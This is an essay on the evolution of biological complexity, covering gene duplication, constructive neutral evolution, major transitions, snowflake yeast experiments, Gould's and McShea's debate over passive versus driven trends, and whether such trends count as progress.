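New parts often begin as copies of old ones. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a gene, and because one copy can keep doing the original job, mutations in the other do less harm. Most duplicates decay, but occasionally a mutation gives one a new use.

Human colour vision became more complex through gene duplication. Most mammals have two kinds of cone, the cells in the eye that detect colour. In an ancestor of humans, apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the gene for one of the light-sensitive pigments was duplicated. A few mutations shifted one pigment towards red and left the other sensitive to green. With three kinds of cone instead of two, the animals could distinguish colours that had looked alike, such as those of ripe fruit and leaves, and selection could preserve the new kind.

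A duplicate gene can also resolve a conflict between two jobs. The Antarctic eelpout is a fish that lives in water cold enough to freeze its blood, but it has an antifreeze protein that binds to ice crystals and stops them growing. In 2010, Cheng Deng, Christina Cheng and colleagues traced this protein to a gene for an enzyme that helps make a sugar. The enzyme already bound weakly to ice, but changes that strengthened this binding would have impaired its role in making the sugar. After the gene was duplicated, one copy kept that role, while the other lost it and came to code for the antifreeze protein. Darwin had described the same route for whole organs, such as the gut of the dragonfly larva.

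### Parts that become necessary without being useful

A duplicated gene can also become indispensable without doing anything new, a process biologists call constructive neutral evolution. The changes are neutral in that they don't affect fitness when they occur, so drift can spread them through a population.

The best-studied case is a proton pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic. Most organisms whose cells have a nucleus build the pump's rotating ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi use three. The extra kind arose when a gene duplication in an ancestor of fungi produced two proteins, Vma3 and Vma11, from one. Vma11 now fits only beside one face of the ring's other protein, Vma16, and Vma3 fits only in the remaining places, so yeast needs both.

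Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, inferred the sequence of the ancestral protein from living species and made the protein in modern yeast. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* explains that it could fill the positions of both its descendants. The researchers then put one historical mutation from each descendant's lineage into separate copies of the ancestral protein. These two mutations were enough to restrict each copy to its own positions and make both copies necessary.

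Counting the possible losses shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the ring needs two kinds of contact, L and R, and a single protein provides both. After a duplication, the two copies have four working contacts in total, so any one can fail without harm. If copy 1 loses L, copy 2 must keep its own L, but either copy can still safely lose R. If copy 1 loses R, it is useless and the cell can discard it, which restores the original arrangement. If copy 2 loses R, the cell needs both copies. If these losses are equally likely, half of these histories end in a more complex ring. In real genes, though, many mutations disable a whole copy at once, which makes the simpler ending more common.

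The change is also hard to undo. Selection would not help spread a mutation that restored the lost contact in one copy, because the other copy already supplies that contact and the mutation would give no immediate advantage. Further mutations could also make the two copies more and more different.

The experiment is strong evidence that the extra part could have become necessary without improving the pump. Finnigan and colleagues found no apparent new function, although laboratory growth tests could miss a small advantage in the wild. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications in which the two copies seem to have diverged similarly. This pattern would fit a process that requires only common kinds of mutation. But biologists also treat repeated changes as a possible sign of selection, so the repetition does not settle which explanation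 is right.

### Do parts drift apart by themselves?

In 2010, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a more general principle, the zero-force evolutionary law. As McShea (2023) restates it in *Evolutionary Success*, the parts of an organism tend to become different from one another in the absence of selection, because each accumulates its own accidental changes. Similarly, the pickets of a new fence are all alike, but after twenty years one has cracked, another has rotted and a third has lost its paint.

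Suppose two body segments start at the same length and each follows an independent random walk, growing or shrinking by one unit at every step. They may come closer together at any step, but on average they move apart. The average squared difference between their lengths after n steps is 2n, so after 50 steps it is 100, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 10 units.

The main objection is that the law's condition rarely holds. Selection acts on most parts that matter to an organism, and repeated parts seldom change independently. The same genes control the development of the left and right legs, so a mutation that lengthens one usually lengthens both. If complexity fails to rise, supporters of the law can always suggest that selection or development prevented it, much as supporters of limits on diversity can suggest that the limit has moved. Unless somebody can measure these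 opposing forces, the law is true of an idealised case, but we can learn little from it about actual lineages.

Leonore Fleming and McShea tried to avoid this problem in 2013 by examining laboratory mutants of the fruit fly, which are sheltered from most natural selection. The mutants had more varied parts than normal flies, and the difference was greater in parts under weaker constraint. That supports the law, but perhaps less than it seems, because geneticists tend to notice and keep flies that look odd.

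The zero-force law also doesn't explain well what happens after selection stops protecting a part. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations often have no working eyes. Their two eyes may have become less alike as they decayed, but then the eyes disappeared. The law gives a good reason to expect duplicated parts to diverge, but it is a much weaker guide to how many kinds of parts a lineage will end up with, because random change also destroys parts.

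### When several individuals become one

The largest increases in nesting occurred when organisms joined together. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their list also included changes in how information is passed on, such as the genetic code and human language. In the narrower sense used here, a major transition occurs when formerly independent replicators come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe began living inside another and became the mitochondrion, cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers.

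*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two kinds of transition that join separate organisms into one unit. Fraternal transitions join relatives, like the cells of a body, while egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, like the mitochondrion and its host. Rainey then asks whether people and AI systems could ever form such a unit.

Relatives can begin to cooperate simply by staying together. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping when

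r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, both in offspring, and r is their relatedness. Cells that descend from one recent ancestor by simple division have a relatedness of 1, so helping pays whenever it produces more offspring than it costs. For unrelated partners r is 0, and each has to get something back.

Specialising can then increase the benefit, but only for some tasks. Suppose two cells need two products, and each cell has one unit of effort to spend. If effort x yields x² of a product, two cells that divide their effort equally make 2 × ¼, or ½, of each product, while two specialists make 1 of each. If effort x yields the square root of x instead, the generalists make about 1.4 of each, and the specialists still make only 1. Specialising can also help when tasks interfere with each other. Certain cyanobacteria grow in chains and take nitrogen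 from the air with an enzyme that the oxygen they release would destroy. About one cell in ten stops producing oxygen and supplies nitrogen to its neighbours, which feed it in return.

Cooperating groups are vulnerable to cheats. A mutant cell that takes from the group and gives nothing back can outgrow its neighbours, so selection within the group favours it even if the group suffers. Cancer is the familiar example, and in rare cases the cancer cells outlive the body they arose in. Rainey describes cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have become independent lineages.

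Starting each new body from a single cell limits this conflict. If groups reproduce by splitting in half, a cheat can keep spreading inside each half. If every group grows from one cell, a cheat's offspring form a group of only cheats, which does badly against groups of cooperators. Other controls limit conflict inside a colony or a cell. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, and most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so different lines of mitochondria have little chance to compete within one cell.

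Linking partners physically has a similar effect. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* describes an experiment with two RNAs in droplets, one encoding the copying enzyme and the other an enzyme that helps supply building blocks. Over many rounds of copying, some of the RNAs joined end to end. A joined molecule takes longer to copy, but its two parts cannot be separated when a droplet divides.

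It becomes hard for the parts to return to living alone once they have lost abilities they would need. The nitrogen-fixing cells of cyanobacteria cannot divide. Most of the genes that mitochondria need are now in the cell nucleus, and the workers of some ant species have no ovaries. As in the fungal ring, but on a larger scale, each part can lose an ability that another supplies, and after enough such losses no part can do without the others.

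### Snowflake yeast

The early steps towards a multicellular body can evolve quickly enough to observe in the laboratory. In 2012, William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues reported an experiment on ten populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the lowest hundredth of the liquid to fresh broth. Clusters of cells sink faster than single cells, so this procedure favoured cells that stayed together. Within 60 days all ten populations contained branching clusters, which the researchers called snowflakes.

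A snowflake yeast cluster forms because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. Later work showed that disabling a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to cause this, so the new level of nesting began with the loss of a gene's function. The clusters reproduce when a branch breaks off. All the cells in a branch descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster usually consists of close relatives, which makes it hard for cheats to spread. The clusters also evolved a higher rate of cell death, and dead cells form weak points where branches break. The team saw this as an early division of labour, though the deaths may partly be a side effect of other changes.

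Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues continued the selection for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, and published the results in 2023. They kept 15 populations under three regimes that differed in the yeast's use of oxygen. In all five populations that could not use oxygen, clusters grew about 20,000 times larger and became visible to the naked eye. Their cells had become longer, and their branches had tangled together so tightly that the clusters were about 10,000 times as tough. The populations that used oxygen remained microscopic. Oxygen opened new niches for animals, but here it hindered the first increase in size because it does not reach far into a cluster. Cells near the surface benefit most, so a large cluster grows more slowly.

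Kai Tong, Ratcliff and colleagues extended the record to 1,000 days in 2025. In the ten populations they followed, yeast with four sets of chromosomes replaced yeast with two within the first 50 days, and the four-set yeast persisted to the end. Laboratory yeast with four sets usually reverts, but here the doubling made cells larger and longer, which produced larger clusters. In the same year, Nishant Narayanasamy and colleagues found that big clusters stir the liquid around them by feeding. Broth that has lost its sugar is lighter, so it rises and draws fresh broth in, giving the clusters a crude circulation even though no part of them evolved to provide it.

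These experiments show that groups can form easily and that selection can then greatly change their size and strength, but they provide less evidence about the later stages. Even the largest clusters have nothing like an animal's specialised tissues. Yeast also has multicellular ancestors and may retain useful traits from them. When Ratcliff's team tried similar selection on a single-celled alga without such ancestors, only one of 20 populations evolved clusters. María Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano reported in 2019 that when selection strongly favoured single cells, recently evolved snowflakes quickly reverted to them in every population. Forming a group is therefore only the start of a major transition, which also requires the parts to become unable to leave.

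### Built by selection, or accumulated

Even if an organism needs a complex structure, selection may not have built it. In the fungal ring, for example, removing Vma11 disables the pump, but the ancestral pump worked without it. To find out whether selection favoured a part when it first appeared, researchers have to compare the structure with its ancestor rather than with a modern version that has the part removed.

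Neutral evolution and selection can both contribute to the complexity of one molecule. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood of vertebrates, has four protein chains and evolved from a single-chain ancestor. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* describes the reconstruction of the steps between them. The first step, from one chain to two, may have been neutral. The second, from two to four, immediately allowed the chains to cooperate, so that binding oxygen at one site makes it easier to bind at the others. Selection could favour the second step only because the first had already happened.

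Joe Thornton, whose laboratory studied the ring, said in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012) that he expected many molecular complexes to have similar histories of tinkering, decay and luck. That may be true of molecules whose parts fit together after a few mutations. Such a history is much less likely to explain an eye or an antifreeze protein, in which many features have to suit a demanding job.

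## Does the history of life show a trend towards complexity?

Selection and drift can each add parts to a lineage or remove them. Yet the largest and most elaborate organisms appeared late in the history of life, and for a long time most biologists took this as a sign that evolution tends to produce complexity. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the same pattern would appear even if lineages lost complexity as often as they gained it.

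### Spreading away from a wall

Gould argued that the first cells must have been close to the lower limit of complexity for living things, which he called the left wall, because chemistry alone is very unlikely to produce anything more elaborate. Their descendants could become much more complex but hardly any simpler. As lineages multiplied and changed, some moved away from the wall, so the complexity of the most complex organism alive tended to increase. Bacteria stayed near the wall and have always been the most common form of life. Gould saw animals as the thin tail of a distribution of complexity whose peak has hardly moved.

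He compared this to a drunkard who staggers out of a bar onto a pavement between the bar's wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to take him towards the wall as towards the gutter, but he cannot walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter.

A small calculation gives the same result. Suppose eight lineages start at complexity level 1. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up and half move down, except that any lineage that would drop below level 1 stays there.

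| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The mean doubles in three steps, although any lineage above level 1 is as likely to fall as to rise. All the increase comes from lineages at level 1, because the limit blocks their downward moves. The mean rises more slowly as fewer lineages remain at level 1. With many lineages, it reaches about 8.5 after 100 steps but takes 400 steps to reach about 16.5.

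As Miconi points out, Gould accepted that the most complex creatures have become more elaborate over time. He denied that evolution has a general bias towards complexity. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, a critique of Gould's book, objects that larger and more complex bodies need more energy, so organisms cannot become more complex by chance without some benefit that outweighs this need. This is true of most new parts, but it doesn't refute Gould, because selection can act strongly on every lineage and still favour more parts in some and fewer in others, so that the gains and losses roughly balance.

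Average complexity can rise even if most lineages have a slight tendency to become simpler, as Gould suggested they may. The critique also calls this suggestion absurd, on the grounds that if life began simple, the overall trend must have been upwards. But if lineages in the walk above move up 40% of the time and down 60% of the time, the mean still rises from 1 and eventually settles at 3, because the limit keeps the average above its starting point.

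### Three tests for a bias

McShea, who helped formulate the zero-force law, gave biologists the terms for this dispute. In a passive trend, average or maximum complexity rises because lineages spread away from a lower limit, with no general bias towards increase, whereas in a driven trend it rises because most lineages are biased towards increase. A lineage that is already complex will probably become more so if the trend is driven, but if the trend is passive, it is about as likely to become simpler as more complex.

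*Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) describes two ways to tell a driven trend from a passive one. One is to track the complexity of the simplest members of a group. If most lineages are becoming more complex, this minimum should rise over time, so a rising minimum suggests a driven trend. A stable minimum is harder to interpret, because a weak bias towards complexity can leave some lineages at the bottom. The test also assumes that the group is becoming more diverse, since the minimum can rise just because the simplest species have died out. For life as a whole, the survival of bacteria fits a passive trend but does not rule out a weakly driven one.

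Comparing ancestors with their descendants is a more direct way to tell a driven trend from a passive one. Increases in complexity should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, but the two should be about equally common if it is passive, as long as the ancestors are far enough above the lower limit to move either way. Palaeontologists can rarely identify the actual ancestor of a fossil species, however, so they usually compare earlier and later relatives.

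Testing for a trend requires comparing many lineages, as horses show. For about their first 35 million years, horses stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms. After that, some lineages grew, others stayed about the same size and others shrank. A textbook series that leads from the earliest horses to the modern horse looks like a steady increase in size because it leaves out the other lineages. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, the same history would not look like a trend towards larger size.

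McShea's third test, published in 1994, uses smaller groups within the main one. When lineages spread away from a lower limit, most stay near it and a few go far, so the distribution of the whole group has a long upper tail. If the trend is passive, a smaller group well above the limit should lack this tail, because its members can move equally easily in both directions. If the trend is driven, the bias should give the smaller group a long upper tail as well. The test doesn't require data on ancestors, but a smaller group may have a lopsided distribution for other reasons, such as a limit that applies only to its way of life.

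### Backbones and limbs

For any of these tests, researchers need parts they can compare across species. McShea chose the vertebrae, the bones of the backbone, and measured how much they differ from each other within one animal, after correcting for the animal's size. If four vertebrae are all 10 millimetres long, their average difference from the mean is zero. If they are 6, 8, 12 and 14 millimetres long, the mean is still 10 millimetres, but the average difference is 3 millimetres.

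The vertebrae of most fish, ancient and modern, vary little along the column, while those of mammals vary considerably. The maximum variation has therefore risen since the first fish, and the mean almost certainly has too. But the minimum has stayed roughly at the level of fish, and McShea found no bias towards increase when he compared ancestors with descendants. Both results suggest a passive trend.

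Another way of measuring the same structure gives a different answer. In 2023, Yimeng Li, Marcello Ruta and colleagues counted the vertebrae in each region of the backbone, such as the neck, chest and lower back, in 1,136 living mammal species. They treated a backbone as more complex if it had more vertebrae and if these were more evenly divided among the regions. They used an evolutionary tree to infer what the ancestors were like, and found strong evidence of a trend towards complexity. But inferring ancestors from living species is risky when there is a trend, because the extinct species that would show the starting point are missing.

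The best evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, the group that includes shrimps, crabs and lobsters. A brine shrimp swims with a row of limbs that are nearly all alike, whereas a lobster has feelers, jaws, claws, walking legs and swimming limbs. *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills, 2008) measured how much an animal's limbs differ from one another in 66 fossil and living groups, mostly orders (crabs and their close relatives, for example), and found a clear increase over roughly the last 540 million years.

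The researchers then made 12 comparisons, each between an extinct group from the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 252 million years ago, and its living relatives. The living relatives had more differentiated limbs in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on which of five measures was used. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten or more rises in twelve would happen about 2% of the time. New fossil groups also tended to have more types of limb than the average at the time, and those about to disappear tended to have more limbs of the same type.

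*Complexity in Crustaceans* (2009), a biologist's blog post about the study, suggests that complex lineages may have split more often or died out less often than simple ones, which would raise average complexity even if no lineage changed. This may be part of the explanation, but it cannot account for the 12 pairs, in which the limbs changed within related lines.

Two omissions could make the trend look stronger than it is. A reader of the blog post noted that the study left out insects, which descend from crustaceans, according to Susquehanna University's course notes. Most adult insects have no legs on the abdomen. The study also covered only free-living crustaceans, so it excluded parasites such as *Sacculina*, a barnacle that grows through a crab's body and has no limbs as an adult. The result is good evidence of a bias among free-living aquatic crustaceans, but not among all the descendants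 of the first crustacean. In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, Adamowicz adds that the trend does not describe the history of all life, since bacteria are among the most successful living things.

Arthropods, the wider group that includes crustaceans, show a similar but less certain pattern. McShea describes a 1974 study by John Cisne, which found that the mean and maximum number of limb types in free-living aquatic arthropods rose for about half of the last 540 million years and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend.

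Recent work casts doubt on whether that rise was steady. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (2025) reports that arthropods' bodies have become more clearly divided into specialised regions, but that biologists know little about when or how quickly this happened. It describes an early relative of the arthropods that lived about 506 million years ago and already had a distinct rear region crowded with gills. Arthropod bodies may therefore have been less simple at the start than biologists once assumed. *The development and evolution of arthropod tagmata* (2025), a review, notes that the body regions stay much the same within each class, such as the insects, so much of the increase may have happened while the classes were forming.

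Not every increase lasts, either. Ammonoids, which were relatives of squid, had coiled shells divided into chambers. The edges of the walls between the chambers left a wavy line on the shell, and in many later species this line has curves within curves. McShea reports that in 1992 George Boyajian and Timothy Lutz found that the average intricacy of these lines rose over the first half of the group's history and then fell slightly. They judged the rise to be passive.

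### Cell types and levels of nesting

All these studies assume that a change in one structure reflects a change in the whole animal, and McShea warns that nobody has tested this assumption. Cell types avoid the problem because every animal has them. In 1993, James Valentine and colleagues took living species they considered primitive members of their groups, and plotted the number of cell types in each against the time when the group's body plan arose. The maximum number of cell types rises over time.

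McShea thought the method promising but the data misleading. Biologists have studied the cells of humans and other vertebrates more closely than those of most other animals, so they have probably divided them into finer types. A living member of an ancient group may also have fewer cell types than its extinct relatives had. The maximum number of cell types could have risen sharply when the main groups of animals appeared and changed little since.

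Newer counts of cell types group cells by which genes are active in them instead of by how they look. In 2021, Jacob Musser and colleagues found 18 cell types in a freshwater sponge, and in 2022 the Tabula Sapiens Consortium reported more than 400 in 24 human tissues and organs. Researchers decide how finely to divide the cells, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but a different choice would probably not close such a large gap. The amount of DNA is not a good substitute for these counts as a measure of complexity, since the South American lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a human.

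The growth in cell types could still be passive. Organisms with only one cell type exist today, so the minimum has not risen, and nobody has reliable counts for enough ancestors and descendants to look for a bias towards more cell types.

The rise in nesting is the least controversial trend. Each major transition that joined organisms into a larger whole raised the maximum number of nested levels by one. There have been too few of these transitions to test statistically for a bias, so in 2007 Jonathan Marcot and McShea looked at smaller changes. They used published evolutionary trees to test whether groups become more tightly integrated more often than they become less so. Most of their tests found no significant difference, and several groups showed a bias towards less integration.

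Colonial animals support this mixed picture. McShea reports that most early sponges were solitary, whereas most modern sponge species consist of repeated modules. The first corals, however, were already colonial, and the share of colonial genera has declined since. Lineages seem able to move up a level without any general pressure to do so. Those whose parts can no longer live separately will stay at the higher level, which helps the maximum to last once it has risen.

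### Why body size is a poor substitute

Researchers can measure size in far more fossils than they can measure cell types, so the longest records are of size. But size isn't the same as complexity. Snowflake yeast, for example, forms large but simple clusters.

*Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (Payne, Boyer and colleagues, 2009) compiles the sizes of the largest known fossils from each era or period. The data set has only 93 measurements, but each is an upper bound on the sizes of many smaller specimens. Maximum volume increased by about 16 orders of magnitude. About three quarters of these orders of magnitude came in two jumps, one about 1.9 billion years ago and the other between 600 and 450 million years ago, which together took up about a fifth of the history of life. Since then, the maximum has risen relatively little. The giant sequoia, the largest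 living organism, has about a thousand times the volume of the largest shelled cephalopod of 450 million years ago.

The simplest form of Gould's model does not fit these jumps. With a constant number of lineages, the maximum should grow with the square root of time, as the mean roughly did in the walk above. Half of the increase should then have come in the first quarter of life's history, with slower growth afterwards. Payne and colleagues conclude that a single spreading process cannot explain the record. But a passive spread could still be part of the explanation if upper limits held it back and something removed those limits twice.

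Organisms probably had to become more complex to overcome those limits. The first jump required cells with a nucleus, and the second required bodies made of many such cells. But complexity was not enough by itself. A red alga with many cells lived about 1.2 billion years ago, some 600 million years before the second jump began. Payne and colleagues note that both jumps roughly coincide with increases in oxygen, and suggest that organisms already had the potential to grow larger but lacked the oxygen.

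Later work complicates oxygen's role. In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021), snowflake yeast readily evolved larger clusters when it could not use oxygen or had plenty of it, but not when oxygen was limited. A small amount of oxygen may therefore have delayed the evolution of large bodies until levels rose enough to allow them. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans*, a 2026 review, treats oxygen as permitting animals to evolve rather than as a single trigger. It adds that oxygen remained patchy in the sea long after it had built up in the air.

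*Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), a larger study, shows that a trend can also arise because some groups multiply more than others. It compares the sizes of 17,208 genera from the last 542 million years. The mean volume increased by a factor of 150 and the maximum by more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of 10. By McShea's first test, the falling minimum is not evidence of a driven trend. But a model of random spread from a small starting size could not reproduce the increase.

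Most of the increase came from differences between classes of animals. Jonathan Payne, a member of the team, explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to evolution, bigger really is better* that classes that were larger early on diversified more than the others. Suppose four genera have a volume of 1 and a fifth has a volume of 10, so the mean is 2.8. If the large genus gives rise to five more of the same size, the mean rises to 6.4, although no genus has grown. Large size might have helped those classes diversify, or they might have had another advantage that happened to go with it.

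*Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, published in January 2026, challenges Gould more directly. It compares the geometry of living forms and finds that physical and biological constraints have led separate lineages towards similar shapes. It concludes that life followed the most statistically probable path as differences in body size and levels of nesting accumulated. The study gives good reason to think that lineages evolve more easily in some directions than in others. But a passive spread would also produce a growing range of sizes, so the pattern does not show that most lineages are biased towards complexity.

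### A law of increasing functional information?

Some researchers think the trend is a law of nature that extends well beyond biology. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* that a system's functional information will increase over time if the system is subject to selection for one or more functions. In other words, selection should lead to arrangements that do their job better and are therefore rarer.

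The law is meant to cover any system that has many interacting parts, keeps generating new arrangements of them, and retains some arrangements more than others. Stars fit because they began mainly with hydrogen and helium, and fusion and stellar explosions have since produced more than 100 elements. Minerals also fit, since about 20 kinds condensed around ancient stars and mineralogists have identified more than 5,900 on Earth. Minerals and atoms do not have offspring that resemble them, so this is selection in a broader sense than Lewontin's. Wong and colleagues count mere stability as a function, along with the ability to keep a process going or to generate novelty.

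In biology, whether the law holds depends heavily on which function we choose. Spiegelman's RNA became much better at being copied in a test tube but lost the ability to infect bacteria. Its functional information for copying may well have risen, as the law predicts, but for infection it fell to zero. RNA has four kinds of building block, so a molecule N blocks long can have at most 2N bits of functional information. Spiegelman's RNA lost 83% of its length, so this maximum also fell by 83%. The law can therefore hold while a molecule loses genes, which means it is not a law of growing complexity in the sense of more parts.

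A change in the environment can also reverse an increase in functional information. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) cites work on protease, an enzyme that HIV needs to multiply. The enzyme's functional information fell when patients took antiviral drugs, then rose again as the virus evolved resistance. If the law, like Fisher's theorem, applies only while the function and the environment stay the same, it is much less useful for predicting four billion years of history.

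In 2024 the ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein criticised the proposal on other grounds, arguing that complexity evolves like any other trait, that the law does not account for how widespread simple organisms are, and that "selection for" function wrongly suggests an agent with a goal. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answer that the wording is a matter of semantics and that they do not claim such an agent exists. They also argue that bacteria look simple only in isolation, because most live in communities that share nutrients and divide tasks.

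The reply convincingly answers the objection about wording, but not the one about bacteria. A community of bacteria may well contain more functional information than a single cell, but that is a claim about ecosystems and does not show that the bacteria themselves have become more complex. Wong and colleagues also state that the functional information of the biosphere has clearly increased since life began. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Measuring it would require estimating how many of the possible biospheres would function as well as ours.

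Other researchers have begun to use the law. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, lists it among the principles of biology, but describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain itself and carry out functions. This differs from the rarity of an arrangement and is harder to quantify. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, which applied the idea to ageing in 2025, warns that the word "function" may mislead. The proposal is better described as a research programme than as a law until its supporters specify the function in advance and measure functional information in systems where it could have either risen or fallen.

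### One question, several answers

The measures cannot simply be combined into a verdict on complexity overall. McShea notes that a balloon can be larger than a cannonball in volume but smaller in mass. In the same way, a trilobite might have fewer parts than a human but more interactions among them. In 1996 he thought that the evidence on animals supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". We can now say more, but only one measure at a time:

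- **Levels of nesting:** the maximum has certainly risen, and the smaller changes that researchers can test show no general bias upwards.
- **Cell types:** the maximum has risen, and the mean very probably has too, but nobody knows whether the trend was driven.
- **Limbs and vertebrae:** the trend was probably driven in free-living crustaceans, while the answer for backbones depends on whether researchers compare the shapes of vertebrae or their numbers.
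- **Functional information:** selection can increase it in molecules, but there is no measured trend for whole organisms.

Gould's explanation is still the simplest for life as a whole, although it requires that the upper limits on complexity have moved. It is compatible with a driven trend in crustaceans, because a bias towards complexity in one group need not extend to bacteria or to the parasites that lost their guts and nerves.

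## Would such a trend be progress?

A trend towards complexity, even a driven one, need not be progress. People who call evolution progressive may mean that some quantity increases, that organisms get better at something, or that the change is good. None of these claims implies the next. A burglar who carries more tools every year does not necessarily open locks any faster, and if he does, the change is not good for his neighbours.

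By the time he wrote *Full House*, Gould accepted the first claim for the most complex organisms, but he denied that the increase was progress, because he thought it was random. One of his critics recalls in *The Accidental Creationist* (Beliefnet, 2002) that in 1989 Gould had resisted even the first claim. Richard Dawkins defended the second claim in *Human chauvinism* (1997), his review of *Full House*. Hugh Desmond defends a different version of it in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress* (2021). The third claim is the oldest, and the economist Amartya Sen attacked it in *On the Darwinian View of Progress* (London Review of Books, 1992).

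### How biologists came to avoid the word

The idea that living things form a scale is much older than evolutionary theory. TalkOrigins Archive traces it to the late Neoplatonist philosophers, who ranked everything in existence by its perfection. Many Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries also believed that society was improving, and came to see the history of life as progress towards themselves.

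Darwin was of two minds about progress. Charles Pence recounts in *The Modern Synthesis and the Elimination of "Progress" from Evolution* (2024) that Darwin told himself, in the margin of another author's book, not to use the words "higher" and "lower". But near the end of *On the Origin of Species* Darwin argued that selection works for the good of each being, and so "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". This conclusion does not follow, because the change that most benefits an intestinal worm may be the loss of an organ.

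The British biologist Julian Huxley tried to make progress a scientific term in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942). He defined it as an increase in organisms' control over their environment and their independence from it. Specialising in one way of life did not count. He thought that only the human lineage could still progress much further. The historian William Provine later argued that Huxley had imposed his own cultural values on evolution. Huxley had seen this danger, though, and wrote in a 1936 paper quoted by McShea that any purpose in evolution is only apparent and that people must formulate their own purpose for the future.

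The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson was more cautious. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949) he considered several possible criteria for progress, such as complexity, dominance and adaptability, and found that a lineage could rise by one and fall by another. The closest he found to a general trend was life's expansion into new places and new ways of living, some of which living things had created, but even this expansion had suffered reversals. He concluded that progress had occurred within evolution but was not essential to it.

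By then biologists were combining Darwin's theory with genetics in what they called the modern synthesis. The philosopher Michael Ruse argued in *Monad to Man* (1996) that its leaders, especially Ernst Mayr, the first editor of the journal *Evolution*, deliberately kept the idea of progress out of their research papers so that the field would look like a proper science. Many of them believed in progress and wrote about it for the public. The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book dates this habit of writing separately for scientists and the public back to T. H. Huxley, Julian's grandfather. In *Science and Values*, Ruse uses the history of the idea of progress as a case study for the more general idea that scientists' pursuit of consistency and successful prediction drives other values out of science.

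Pence tested part of this account on 27,762 documents from *Evolution* and a British journal, *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. His program grouped words that tended to occur together into topics, and let each topic change from one five-year period to the next. When *Evolution* began in 1947, "progress" was weakly associated with papers on mathematical models. The association had faded by about 1975 and almost disappeared by 1990. The word remained in a more theoretical topic, which shifted over the years from palaeontology to book reviews and the teaching of evolution. In the British journal, authors used the word in obituaries of scientists but hardly ever when writing about evolution.

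These results confirm that use of the word declined in research on evolutionary models, but Pence acknowledges that they cannot show Mayr intended the decline. The program also ignores word order, so it cannot reliably distinguish an improvement in teeth from progress in the moral sense.

### Dawkins's reply to Gould

Dawkins thought that Gould had refuted the wrong claim. Gould defined progress as an increase in complexity or some similar quality on which humans score well, which Dawkins considered a human prejudice. In *Human chauvinism* he proposed that a lineage progresses when its fit to its own way of life improves cumulatively, as more and more features come to work together. By this definition, bats can progress without being ranked against humans.

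Dawkins argued that selection could not have built complex organs without progress of this kind. Suppose an organ needs ten features, each with one chance in a hundred of appearing in any generation. All ten will appear together about once in 10²⁰ generations. But if each feature is useful as soon as it appears, selection can preserve it while the next one arises, and all ten take only about a thousand generations. A random walk may well add new kinds of parts to an animal, but it will almost never assemble a lens, an iris and a retina that work together. An animal with good eyes must therefore have a long line of ancestors whose eyes generally improved over time.

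Arms races can extend such a series, but Dawkins did not expect any one of them to last through the history of life, because extinctions end them and other lineages have to start again. He suggested that progress over longer periods might come from rare changes that made further evolution easier, such as the origin of bodies built from repeated segments.

Dawkins's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that evolution never improves anything, but it does not contradict Gould's account of complexity. Every complex organ implies a period of improvement. Lineages can also lose organs, however, and we cannot infer from the argument how often they do.

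### Better than whom?

An improvement can be real without changing the results. *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* notes that Gould himself relied on this in *Full House*, where he argued that baseball no longer has batters who hit safely in 40% of their attempts because pitching and fielding have improved. Likewise, a predator may run faster than its ancestors but catch no more prey if the prey have also become faster.

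Competitors can even end up worse off. A tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height. But if every tree in a forest is thirty metres tall, each gets about as much light as if all were three metres tall, and it has to grow and maintain a trunk ten times as long.

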